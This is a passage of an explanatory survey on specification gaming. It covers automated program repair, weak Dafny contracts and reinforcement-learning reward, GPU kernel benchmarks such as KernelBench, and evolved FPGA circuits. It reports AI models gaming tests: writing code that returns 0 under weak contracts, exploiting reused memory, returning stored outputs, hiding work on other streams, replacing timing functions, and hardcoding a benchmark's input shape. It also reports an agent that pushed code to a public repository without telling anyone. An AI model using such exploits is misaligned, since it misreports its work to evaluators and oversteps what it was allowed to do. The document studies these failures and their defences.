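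Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return statement, or deletes a statement. On the same 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. GenProg's more elaborate search did no better, with plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* uses a Java version of Kali to detect weak test suites.

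Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. Another tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's. The score also gave the search little guidance, because for most defects the unrepaired program failed only one test.

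How often a search exploits its tests therefore depends partly on how many correct answers it can reach. If it can reach none, it will return either an exploit or nothing, and stronger tests only make it return nothing more often. Stronger tests do lead to better patches when the search can reach good ones. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports on a later study of 998 bugs, in which test suites that covered more of the program led to better patches. It also describes a heuristic filter that, in a set of 139 patches, blocked 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones.

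### Contracts that a verifier checks

A formal contract covers all inputs, while tests cover only the ones somebody thought to try. Its precondition states what the caller must guarantee about the inputs, and its postcondition states what the program must then guarantee about the result. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a contract for a function that returns the larger of two integers a and b has no precondition beyond their type. The postcondition for the result m has two parts, `m >= a && m >= b` and `m == a || m == b`.

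*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and explains how the verifier works. The verifier works backwards from the postcondition to find the weakest condition on the inputs that guarantees the program will meet it. A solver then tries to prove that the stated precondition implies that condition. Suppose the program returns a if a ≥ b and otherwise returns b. On the first path, the solver must prove that a ≥ a, that a ≥ b, and that a equals a or b, all of which follow from a ≥ b. The proof for the other path is similar, so the program is correct for every pair of integers.

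A contract for a function that returns the larger of two integers, a and b, should require that the result m is at least as large as both and that `m == a || m == b`. If the author forgets the second condition, the proof is still rigorous but guarantees much less. A program that returns a² + b², which is 34 for 3 and 5, now verifies because the square of an integer is never smaller than the integer.

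### A model that learned to use weak contracts

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, against contracts like these. Each task was a programming problem with a Dafny contract and an empty program body to fill in. The tasks came from the benchmark in which Bursuc and colleagues had found some specifications with trivial solutions. Tan used 618 for training and held out 265 for validation.

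An answer earned 1.0 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the contract or used one of the Dafny commands that switch off a proof. The model wrote eight answers to each task. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average of the eight rewards, all divided by their standard deviation.

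The mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. By the end of training it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had risen to 0.752. To find out what the model had learned, Tan read its answers to five validation tasks, logged throughout training. The text the model added to each program had quickly become short, and its answers soon changed little between checkpoints. Tan identified three causes.

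Some contracts were too weak. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition was only `result >= 0`, and the model wrote code that always returned 0.

Other contracts contained the answer. One task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function already defined in the file as a·b − a − b + 1. The model called the helper. That program is right for every input, so a user would have no reason to complain, but Tan wanted the model to learn to work out such formulas. The contract could not require this because it constrained only the result.

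The third cause was the partial credit of 0.1 for code that builds, which had a disproportionate effect on training. If seven of the eight answers earn nothing, the remaining answer has the same advantage whether it earned 0.1 for building or 1.0 for verifying, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of ten. On a task where the model never produced a proof, training therefore pushed it towards code that merely builds as strongly as it would have pushed it towards a lone proof on another task.

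Five tasks are enough to show that these exploits occurred, but not to determine what share of the 0.581 they account for. The rule against changing the contract did not prevent the exploits because they did not require changing it.

Tan next had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate every Dafny task in the full benchmark for difficulty, how faithfully its contract matched the problem, and how much of the solution it leaked. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. In training on the filtered tasks, the validation reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. Since the filter also removed easy tasks, the lower reward doesn't measure how much exploitation there had been before filtering.

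Filtering also made learning harder because the model learns nothing from a group of eight answers that all receive the same reward. If each answer independently verifies with probability p and the reward depends only on verification, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 57% when p is 0.1 but only 8% when p is 0.01. In a later run, a larger model that received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts ended with 31.1% of its validation tasks verified. Tan cautions that too many things changed at once to credit the feedback alone.

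### Sound and complete specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* treats the author's intention and the formal specification as sets of permitted input–output pairs, R_I and R_F. The specification is faithful to the intention if it is both sound and complete. It is sound if R_F ⊆ R_I, so that it permits nothing the author would reject, and complete if R_I ⊆ R_F, so that it permits everything the author would accept.

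The same terms apply separately to preconditions, where the question is which inputs count as valid. The benchmark's example is a search of a sorted list for the first position of a number k, counting from 0, with −1 as the answer if k is absent. Each of these conditions gets it wrong in a different way:

| Condition in the contract | Fault | Case that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list must be strictly increasing | Incomplete precondition | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
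| The list must have the stated length | Unsound precondition | Accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| The result must be a position that holds k | Incomplete postcondition | Rejects −1 when k = 24 is absent |
| The result must be a position that holds k, or −1 if k is absent | Unsound postcondition | Accepts position 3 for k = 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

Unsound postconditions and incomplete preconditions are the more dangerous faults because they let wrong programs verify. Cowbell Packing has an unsound postcondition. An incomplete precondition lets wrong programs through because the verifier doesn't check the program on inputs that the precondition excludes. With the precondition in the top row, a program could still verify if it returned nonsense for every list that contains a duplicate. The other two faults tend to make correct programs fail, and somebody will probably notice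 when nothing verifies.

*Verus-SpecGym* measured how well AI models write faithful specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Many of its test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. To succeed on a problem, a specification had to give the right verdict on every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, and three open-weight models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Stronger models have come out since.

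GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. For nearly a fifth of the problems, it wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also accepted at least one invalid input or incorrect output. It could often solve problems that it had specified wrongly. Of 187 such problems, it wrote a correct Python program for 153.

### Remedies and what they miss

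Asking a model to judge the specifications, as Tan did, takes little effort but misses some wrong ones. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that *Verus-SpecGym* had shown to be wrong, it approved 49.

Another precaution is to freeze the contract before the search for a program begins. When Bakšys and colleagues had a model correct its contracts over several rounds, the postconditions became progressively weaker, so their system fixes the contract first. It accepts a program only if the preconditions are unchanged and all the original postconditions remain, though the model may add more postconditions. An extra postcondition can only make the contract stricter, whereas an extra precondition would reduce the range of inputs the program must handle correctly. Freezing prevents the model from weakening the contract during the search, but it doesn't strengthen a contract that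 was weak from the start.

Before freezing a contract, Bakšys and colleagues test it against known examples to see whether it is too weak. For a program that detects palindromes, the verifier should be able to prove that the contract permits the answer "true" for "aba", but not that it permits "false". (They call the first check soundness and the second completeness, the reverse of the usage above.) The process yielded 2,751 verified programs. It can miss weaknesses on inputs that no example covers. A proof may also fail only because the solver could not find it, so a contract can look stricter than it is. And if a problem has several right answers, an alternative answer that the contract rightly permits may look like a weakness.

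Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, handle the unreliable solver by attempting two proofs, one that the contract accepts an output and one that it rejects it. They count a verdict only when one of the proofs succeeds. Their problem is the reverse of Tan's, because a model must find a contract that an existing program satisfies. An empty contract always passes, and 22.7% of 14,936 verifier-accepted contracts for Java methods had no postcondition. In another 5.6%, the model had altered the program it was supposed to describe.

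They then tested each contract on correct outputs and on altered ones, for instance with 1 or 2 added to a number. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. The measure is rough, since it matched the judgement of two human raters on 67 of 100 contracts, but the gap between "verified" and "useful" is too wide to be explained by this imprecision alone.

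The problem was worst with Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model. It starts with a large stock of candidate conditions and drops those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate, such as requirements that x be positive and that x be negative. No input satisfies such a combined precondition, so the program meets any postcondition vacuously. Houdini had the highest success rate with the verifier, 94% on one benchmark, but only 2% of the methods there ended up with a contract that passed the test on outputs. Vacuity is easy to check for by confirming that the precondition admits some inputs known to be valid, but this check will still miss a precondition that wrongly excludes inputs nobody tried.

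Misu and colleagues also showed coding agents these scores while the agents worked. The share of methods with an adequate contract, measured on tests the agents had not seen, rose by 3 to 16 percentage points. Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most, going from 25% to 41% on the harder benchmark and from 60% to 75% on the other. Three of the six gains were small enough to be due to chance. Stronger contracts are also harder to prove, and the share of contracts that Claude Code got past the verifier on the harder benchmark fell from 68% to 45%.

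Altering outputs does not expose every weak contract. Suppose a function can return only 10, 50 or 100, and its postcondition lists those three values. Every altered output, such as 11 or 48, falls outside the list, so the contract gets a perfect score even though it does not specify which value each input should produce. The method also does not check frame conditions, which state what a program must leave unchanged. A contract can therefore score well and still let the program overwrite data unrelated to its result.

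*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alters the program instead of its output. It makes small changes to a C program, such as replacing an operator, and checks whether the changed program still verifies against the original contract. If it does, the contract fails to distinguish the two programs, and a language model must propose a condition that would. On 50 C files with handwritten reference contracts, the generated contracts covered 75.9% of the reference conditions with this step and 63.3% without it. The step also raised the share of generated conditions that were correct from 85.3% to 96.7%.

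However, an altered program can fail to verify for reasons unrelated to the contract. Misu and colleagues examined a similar score from another benchmark and found that the postcondition had rejected the altered program in only 27% of the failures. Many of the rest were timeouts. A more fundamental problem is that this method strengthens a contract by tying it more closely to what the existing program does, so if the programmer wrote `<` where `<=` was right, the refined contract may well require the mistake.

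## GPU code written by AI

GPU programs are meant to be fast, so their specifications usually combine numerical tests of the output with a measurement of running time. AI models that write these programs have exploited both the tests and the measurement.

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs in thousands of parallel threads. The main processor launches it as a grid of blocks, each with up to 1,024 threads. In the simplest kernel for multiplying two matrices, each thread uses its own number to pick one cell of the result and computes that cell. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) prints such a kernel and lists its assumptions, one of which is that the number of cells is a multiple of 1,024. The launching code divides the number of cells by 1,024 and drops the remainder, so for a result with 1,500 cells it launches one block, and 476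 cells never get a value. Tests that use only multiples of 1,024 cannot reveal this error. Faster kernels depend on many more such conditions, because their threads share memory and have to wait for each other at the right moments.

KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, gives AI models 250 kernels to write. Each task comes with a reference implementation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 larger pieces such as whole neural networks. The benchmark runs the kernel and the reference on the same random inputs. Because rounding can cause small differences, an output y passes against a reference value r if |y − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴|r|. The benchmark also times both programs and divides the reference's time by the kernel's to get the speedup. Its main score is the share of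 tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds a given threshold.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming platform. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Other people soon tried the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana then apologised and explained, in a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. Chief executive David Ha told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", in a report listed as Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David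 Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

The statement did not describe the exploit in detail, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, lists a common one that fits. The test program computes the reference answer first, and the memory that held it may then be reused for the candidate kernel's output. If the kernel does nothing, the old answer is still there, so the kernel passes the comparison and runs very fast because it does no work. Martínez and Sorensen mention that another team fixed this fault in the checker by running the candidate kernel before the reference.

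Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came out that September. It reports an average speedup of 3.13x for a new version of the system on Levels 1 and 2. The average fell to 1.49x when the researchers left out tasks they considered contaminated.

Some of the contaminated tasks allowed large speedups without any fault in the test program. One applied a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they are positive and add up to 1, to a list with a single element. The result is always 1, so the kernel returned that constant and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues call this cheating, but the kernel's output is right for every input of the kind the task specified. The task was flawed because its answer did not depend on most of the work it asked for. In another task, the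 reference multiplied by a diagonal matrix the slow way, and a kernel that just scaled each row was 51 times as fast. That kernel would be useful, although most of the speedup reflects how poor the reference was.

The new benchmark in that paper, robust-kbench, varies the input sizes and starting values and uses more realistic tasks. The best kernels there were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. On two simple tasks, kernels tuned for one input size lost speed on other sizes, but on a larger task they kept their speed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did an outside review of Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 KernelBench tasks, it looked for the fastest archived kernel that a language model judged legitimate. It found one for 52 tasks, with an average speedup of 1.13 by Sakana's own timings, near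 the bottom of Ha's range.

### Stored answers, hidden work and altered clocks

Later systems found more ways to make their code look fast. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 235 tasks in *SOL-ExecBench*, an Nvidia benchmark, and rejected 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) for using exploits.

Some kernels reused stored outputs instead of recomputing them. A timing program runs the same kernel many times to average out noise, and if the inputs stay the same, the kernel only has to compute the output once. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measured speedups of over 1,000 times in early runs for this reason. The test program kept the inputs at the same memory addresses, and an agent wrote a kernel that used the addresses to look up a stored output. The rules let agents edit only the kernel, but that restriction didn't prevent this exploit.

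Other kernels did work that the timer did not measure. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, and a timer attached to one stream misses work on another. In one elaborate case, the kernel computed the right output during the correctness check, but the recorded sequence of operations replayed for timing was empty. A third group replaced the timing functions with versions that reported shorter times.

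| Exploit in *SOL-ExecBench* | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing at lower precision, then converting back | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances |
| Altering the measuring code | 134 | 3.3% | Checking that the timing functions are the originals |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% | Banning extra streams |
| Returning a stored output | 67 | 1.6% | Copying the inputs to new addresses before each run |

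The defences can also exclude legitimate kernels, such as those that use extra streams without cheating. Lin and colleagues ban extra streams anyway because large kernels usually gain little from them.

A kernel's measured time can be checked against the hardware's limits without knowing what exploit it uses. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100. This takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both inputs and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds, either it has not done the full computation or the timer is wrong.

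Most exploits stay within the physical limit. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, this check caught few of the kernels that a language-model reviewer flagged. The size of a speedup is also a poor guide to whether it is real. The kernel for which Luo and colleagues saw false speedups of over 1,000 times ended up with a real speedup of 93 times, but another of their kernels really was 1,101 times as fast as its slow PyTorch reference. The check could also flag a legitimate kernel, because Lin and colleagues calculate the limit from the sizes of the inputs and not their values. A kernel that uses a mathematical shortcut, such as the softmax that always equals 1, could beat that limit.

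### A tolerance larger than the answer

The numerical half of the specification can fail even when the test program works correctly. The softmax of a list x₁, …, x_N has entries e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ). KernelBench's softmax task applies this to each row of a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. Each output row sums to 1, so the average entry is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. No entry can exceed e/393,216, about 7 × 10⁻⁶, because every e^(xᵢ) is between 1 and e.

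The absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁴, more than ten times the largest possible entry, so a kernel that writes zero everywhere passes. Martínez and Sorensen found that the benchmark also accepted a kernel that skipped half of the output, one that shifted every value one place to the right, and one whose threads did not wait for each other's results. On a smaller matrix, the first two were wrong by up to 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, and would have failed. With 1,000 columns, the average entry would be 10⁻³, so a kernel that wrote zeros would also fail.

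Lange and colleagues had already flagged the softmax task in the original benchmark because its outputs were so small. Version 0.1, which Martínez and Sorensen tested, enlarged many of the Level 1 and 2 tasks. Dozens of them had taken only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could hide differences in its speed. Larger tasks give better timings, but they can also weaken the numerical test, because a longer softmax row has smaller entries.

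The same tolerance also rejects correct code. Martínez and Sorensen gave the benchmark the textbook matrix multiplication described earlier, for a task that multiplies a matrix by a vector. It failed, with one output off by 53.5. Each output is a sum of about a million products, which the kernel added from left to right and PyTorch added in some other order. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so once a running total reaches 100,000, the processor rounds each new total to roughly the nearest hundredth. Over a million additions, these errors can build up. When Martínez and Sorensen switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error and feeds it back into the sum, the difference fell to about 0.03, although the kernel still computed the same function.

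Researchers also disagree about whether using lower precision is cheating. Five matrix-multiplication kernels written in Triton, another GPU programming language, failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but passed at 10⁻³. On recent Nvidia chips, Triton defaults to TF32, a faster format that keeps 10 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. Martínez and Sorensen call this choice "equally defensible". Lin and colleagues count lower precision as the most common exploit they found, although they permit it where the result still meets a tight tolerance. KernelBench specifies precision only through its tolerance, so whether a kernel that uses TF32 is cheating depends on what the user needed, which the specification does not record.

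### How much of the speedup was real

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argued in *KernelBench-Verified* that the PyTorch reference should also use TF32. Users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's reference ran without it, so a model could get a large "speedup" just by calling Nvidia's standard matrix library with TF32 enabled. They also added hidden tests that multiplied the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

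The last of these caught a kernel that GPT-5.5 had written for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The ordinary test inputs were all between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. The kernel checked the input's shape and, if it matched the one used in the benchmark, returned the input unchanged, for a reported 374-fold speedup. It ran correct code for any other shape, so testing with more shapes would not have exposed the problem. This is overfitting to tests, as in program repair, but with the test conditions written into the program.

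GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models tested. Its average speedup was 1.43 under the original rules and 0.88 under the corrected ones, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Under the corrected rules, no model averaged above 1 at any level. The change of baseline alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, the hidden tests alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%. At Level 2, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85. Much of the inflation therefore came from an unrealistically slow baseline rather than from kernels that gave wrong answers.

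These figures understate what AI can do with more time. The models in *KernelBench-Verified* had five independent tries at each task and no feedback. Luo and colleagues let agents test and revise their code, using about 1.9 billion tokens in all. In the official evaluation of a 2026 contest, one of the resulting kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an established library. GPT-5.5 also averaged 1.63 at Level 2 in a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default.

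KernelBench does not score memory use. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the Level 1 tasks, partly because a kernel that merges several steps does not have to store the intermediate results. At Level 3, they used less on only 36% of the tasks. Overall, 28% of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch. Such a kernel can be useless on a GPU whose memory is nearly full, even if it is fast in a benchmark.

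More capable models can produce exploits that weaker ones cannot. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, GPT-5.2 wrote kernels that returned constant or stored outputs between 104 and 139 times in each version of the experiment, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini rarely did. Once an agent found an exploit, it tended to keep using it in later attempts. In one version, removing the exploits and the kernels that only called PyTorch lowered GPT-5.2's average speedup from 5.34x to 2.85x.

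Explicitly telling GPT-5-mini not to cheat had mixed results. Across four versions of the experiment, its submissions that only called PyTorch fell from 536 to 95, but those flagged for gaming rose from 97 to 126. A language model did the flagging, and each version ran only once with each prompt, so the rise may be chance. Still, an instruction that worked reliably would have clearly reduced the number flagged.

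Automated screening has done better. KernelBot hosts open GPU programming contests, with public evaluation code and both human and AI entrants. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, added three layers of defence to it: fixed rules written by experts, a check against physical limits, and a language model that looks for new exploits. High-confidence findings from the language model become fixed rules, which take less computation to apply. Over 32 days and three contests for AMD chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after it. A ninefold fall across so many submissions is not chance, but other changes during the contests may have contributed, and neither count includes exploits that nobody recognised.

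### Verified kernels

Martínez and Sorensen argue that better tests will never be enough, and that AI-written kernels should come with proofs. They support this partly with the example of a kernel that behaves correctly unless the input contains a particular secret value, which random tests would almost certainly miss.

Kuiper is a language for writing GPU programs with formal contracts like Dafny's. A translator turns the verified kernels into CUDA. The contract for matrix multiplication requires the output array to hold the product of the two inputs and the inputs to stay unchanged. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with human guidance and review, used Kuiper to write verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench, and these also passed KernelBench's own tests. An earlier system, ProofWright, added proofs to ordinary CUDA code after a model wrote it. It proved 74%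 of Level 1 kernels free of memory errors and of conflicts between threads, but proved only 14% equivalent to the reference code.

A verified softmax kernel cannot skip half its output or shift it by one place. For most tasks, however, the contract guarantees the output's values only approximately. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 exact contracts in their text but mark 22 in their list of tasks. The remaining contracts require the output to approximate the result of unrounded arithmetic but set no bound on the error. The left-to-right sum that was off by 53.5 and the Kahan sum both meet such a contract. A user who cares about accuracy still needs a numerical test or a separate proof of an error bound.

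The verified kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA, and their contracts do not limit running time or the amount of memory they copy. Anyone who rewards an agent for making the kernels faster will still need a timer, and will need to protect it against the same tricks.

A contract can at least make some side effects visible. KernelBench does not check whether a kernel overwrites its inputs. The verified kernel for mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions are from their targets, overwrites the array of predictions. Its contract includes this, so a programmer who reads it will know to keep a copy.

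The proofs depend on the verifier, its solver, the translation to CUDA, Nvidia's compiler and a model of the hardware. Small pieces of unverified code connect each kernel to the benchmark, and Kuiper still assumes a few unproven technical facts. The agents exploited the unverified parts early on. Some submitted wrappers that just called PyTorch, some wrote CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and some built their own test programs with looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned these practices in writing, scanned the code for commands that skip a proof, and reviewed every solution by hand.

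One agent also uploaded a branch of the project to a public repository without telling anyone. Martínez and Sorensen responded by requiring confirmation for network operations, since no check on the finished kernel would have prevented the upload.

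## Circuits evolved on physical hardware

Software normally runs the same way on every working copy of a processor because chip designers keep small physical differences between copies from affecting it. When a search tests circuits directly on a bare chip, those differences can affect the results. Researchers at the University of Sussex ran such searches in the 1990s, and several of the circuits they produced depended on the particular chip, the temperature of the room or other equipment in the laboratory.

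### Scoring on a chip and in a simulator

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip containing a grid of cells and a memory. The bits in the memory determine which logical function each cell computes and which neighbours supply its inputs, so software can change the circuit by writing new bits.

An evolutionary algorithm can treat that string as a genome and breed circuits much as GenProg bred programs. It starts from random strings and flips a few bits in each generation.

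The scores can come from a simulator or from the chip itself, and Layzell (1998) compares the two in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*. A simulated circuit is easier to analyse because it contains only the physical effects programmed into it. But modelling even a few properties of real transistors takes a lot of computing, and simulators are least accurate for the unusual circuits that evolution tends to produce. Most simulators model a common transistor, the BC109, as amplifying current 350 times, while real ones range from 200 to 800. A circuit that needs exactly 350 would pass every simulated test and then fail with most real BC109s.

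A circuit evolved in a simulator can have a hidden dependence on the simulator's assumptions. Scoring circuits on physical hardware removes this problem, but a circuit can then come to depend on any property of that particular device or its surroundings, including effects that no simulator covers, and this dependence can also be hidden.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson says this would be trivially easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, though *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a *New Scientist* feature reposted on swisswuff.ch, presents it as a task that looked impossible for a human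 designer. The task was difficult without these components because each cell of the FPGA reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

Thompson used a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell took 18 configuration bits, so a genome had 1,800 bits. The population was 50. The best genome passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 genomes in that generation came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit flips each.

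To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each tone t to give a reading iₜ. With S₁ for the set of 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ for the 10 kHz tones, the score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ_{t in S₁} iₜ − k₂ Σ_{t in S₁₀} iₜ |

This rewards a large difference between the average output for one tone and for the other. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is useless, and its average voltage should be the same for both tones. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so with k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, copying earned a small score and the search never progressed beyond it. Thompson adjusted the constants to k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 so that copying scored zero.

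An earlier version of the score also failed, for the opposite reason. It gave no credit for small improvements, because it counted only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
| --- | --- |
| First | Constant 5 volts, with a score due to noise |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
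| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the high and low outputs swapped, which the formula allowed because it used an absolute value. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular retelling, gives the circuit at generation 1,400 a success rate of more than 50%, but Thompson measured a voltage difference, not a success rate. The run continued to generation 5,000. At five seconds per circuit, 250,000 evaluations take about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

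### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He eliminated about half of them by tracing every path that could lead to the output. Next, a program picked cells at random and "clamped" them, fixing each cell's computed value at 0 or 1. It kept a clamp if the score did not fall. Some clamps did too little harm to show in the score but had a noticeable effect together, so Thompson settled these cases by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. The finished circuit needed 32 cells.

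Some of the cells that could not be clamped without harm had no connecting path to the output. Thompson shaded them grey in a diagram and gave no count in the text. The usual popular version has 37 gates, five of them disconnected, which would agree with the paper if the 32 were only the connected ones. It also has the circuit failing when those five lost power. Thompson never cut their power, and clamping the grey cells in the top left corner only added stray pulses or a short delay. A grey cell at the bottom right mattered much more. Clamping it badly degraded the circuit, even though the value it computed went nowhere. (Two working connections also ran through that cell, but the clamp did not touch them.)

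In 1996 Thompson conjectured that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis by Thompson and a colleague found that the grey cells all lie on or next to a path that carries signals from one part of the circuit to the others, and that the circuit works only if the delays along that path are right. Changing the delays in a simulation of the receiving parts had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells probably fine-tune the timing, although nobody measured how.

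It was harder to explain how the circuit could measure time. In each cycle the input is high for 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and for 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. The output changed only after the input fell, and it was correct within 200 nanoseconds, even after a single pulse. Yet the circuit seemed completely inactive while the input was high.

The researchers tested several explanations. If signals had been circulating unseen during the pulse, the chip should have used power, but its consumption fell to the idle level. Probes of every feedback loop and a detector built to catch very brief glitches found nothing. The researchers also ruled out two fast oscillations beating against each other, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and the chip warming itself. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour, so the effect seems specific to that type of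 FPGA. They were left to guess that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. In 2002, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* still gave the cause as "possibly parasitic capacitance".

### Heat, and a move across the chip

During the run, the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C, the finished circuit gave a steady high output for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one below 1.6 kHz, so the 10 kHz and 1 kHz test tones were both well clear of the limits. Changing the temperature shifted these limits. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output began to drop briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, it rose briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had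 evolved and got gradually worse outside it. According to Layzell, most commercial chips tolerate around 60 °C in either direction.

Thompson reported that the best circuit's score fell by about 7% when it was moved to a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The same pattern appeared when that new population was moved back to the original region. A later trial on a second chip of the same model also showed degraded performance. Many accounts describe a more severe failure than Thompson's figures show. They say that the circuit would work only on the cells where it evolved, and even Layzell wrote that it "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same one.

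Thompson's specification did not require this tolerance. The test covered one region of one chip over a narrow range of temperatures, and the circuit worked only under roughly those conditions.

### An oscillator that received its signal

Layzell's experiments used the Evolvable Motherboard, a board of about 1,500 electronic switches that can connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. Unlike an FPGA, it lets researchers attach instruments to any point in the circuit. Bird and Layzell describe one experiment that aimed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but the experiment included none.

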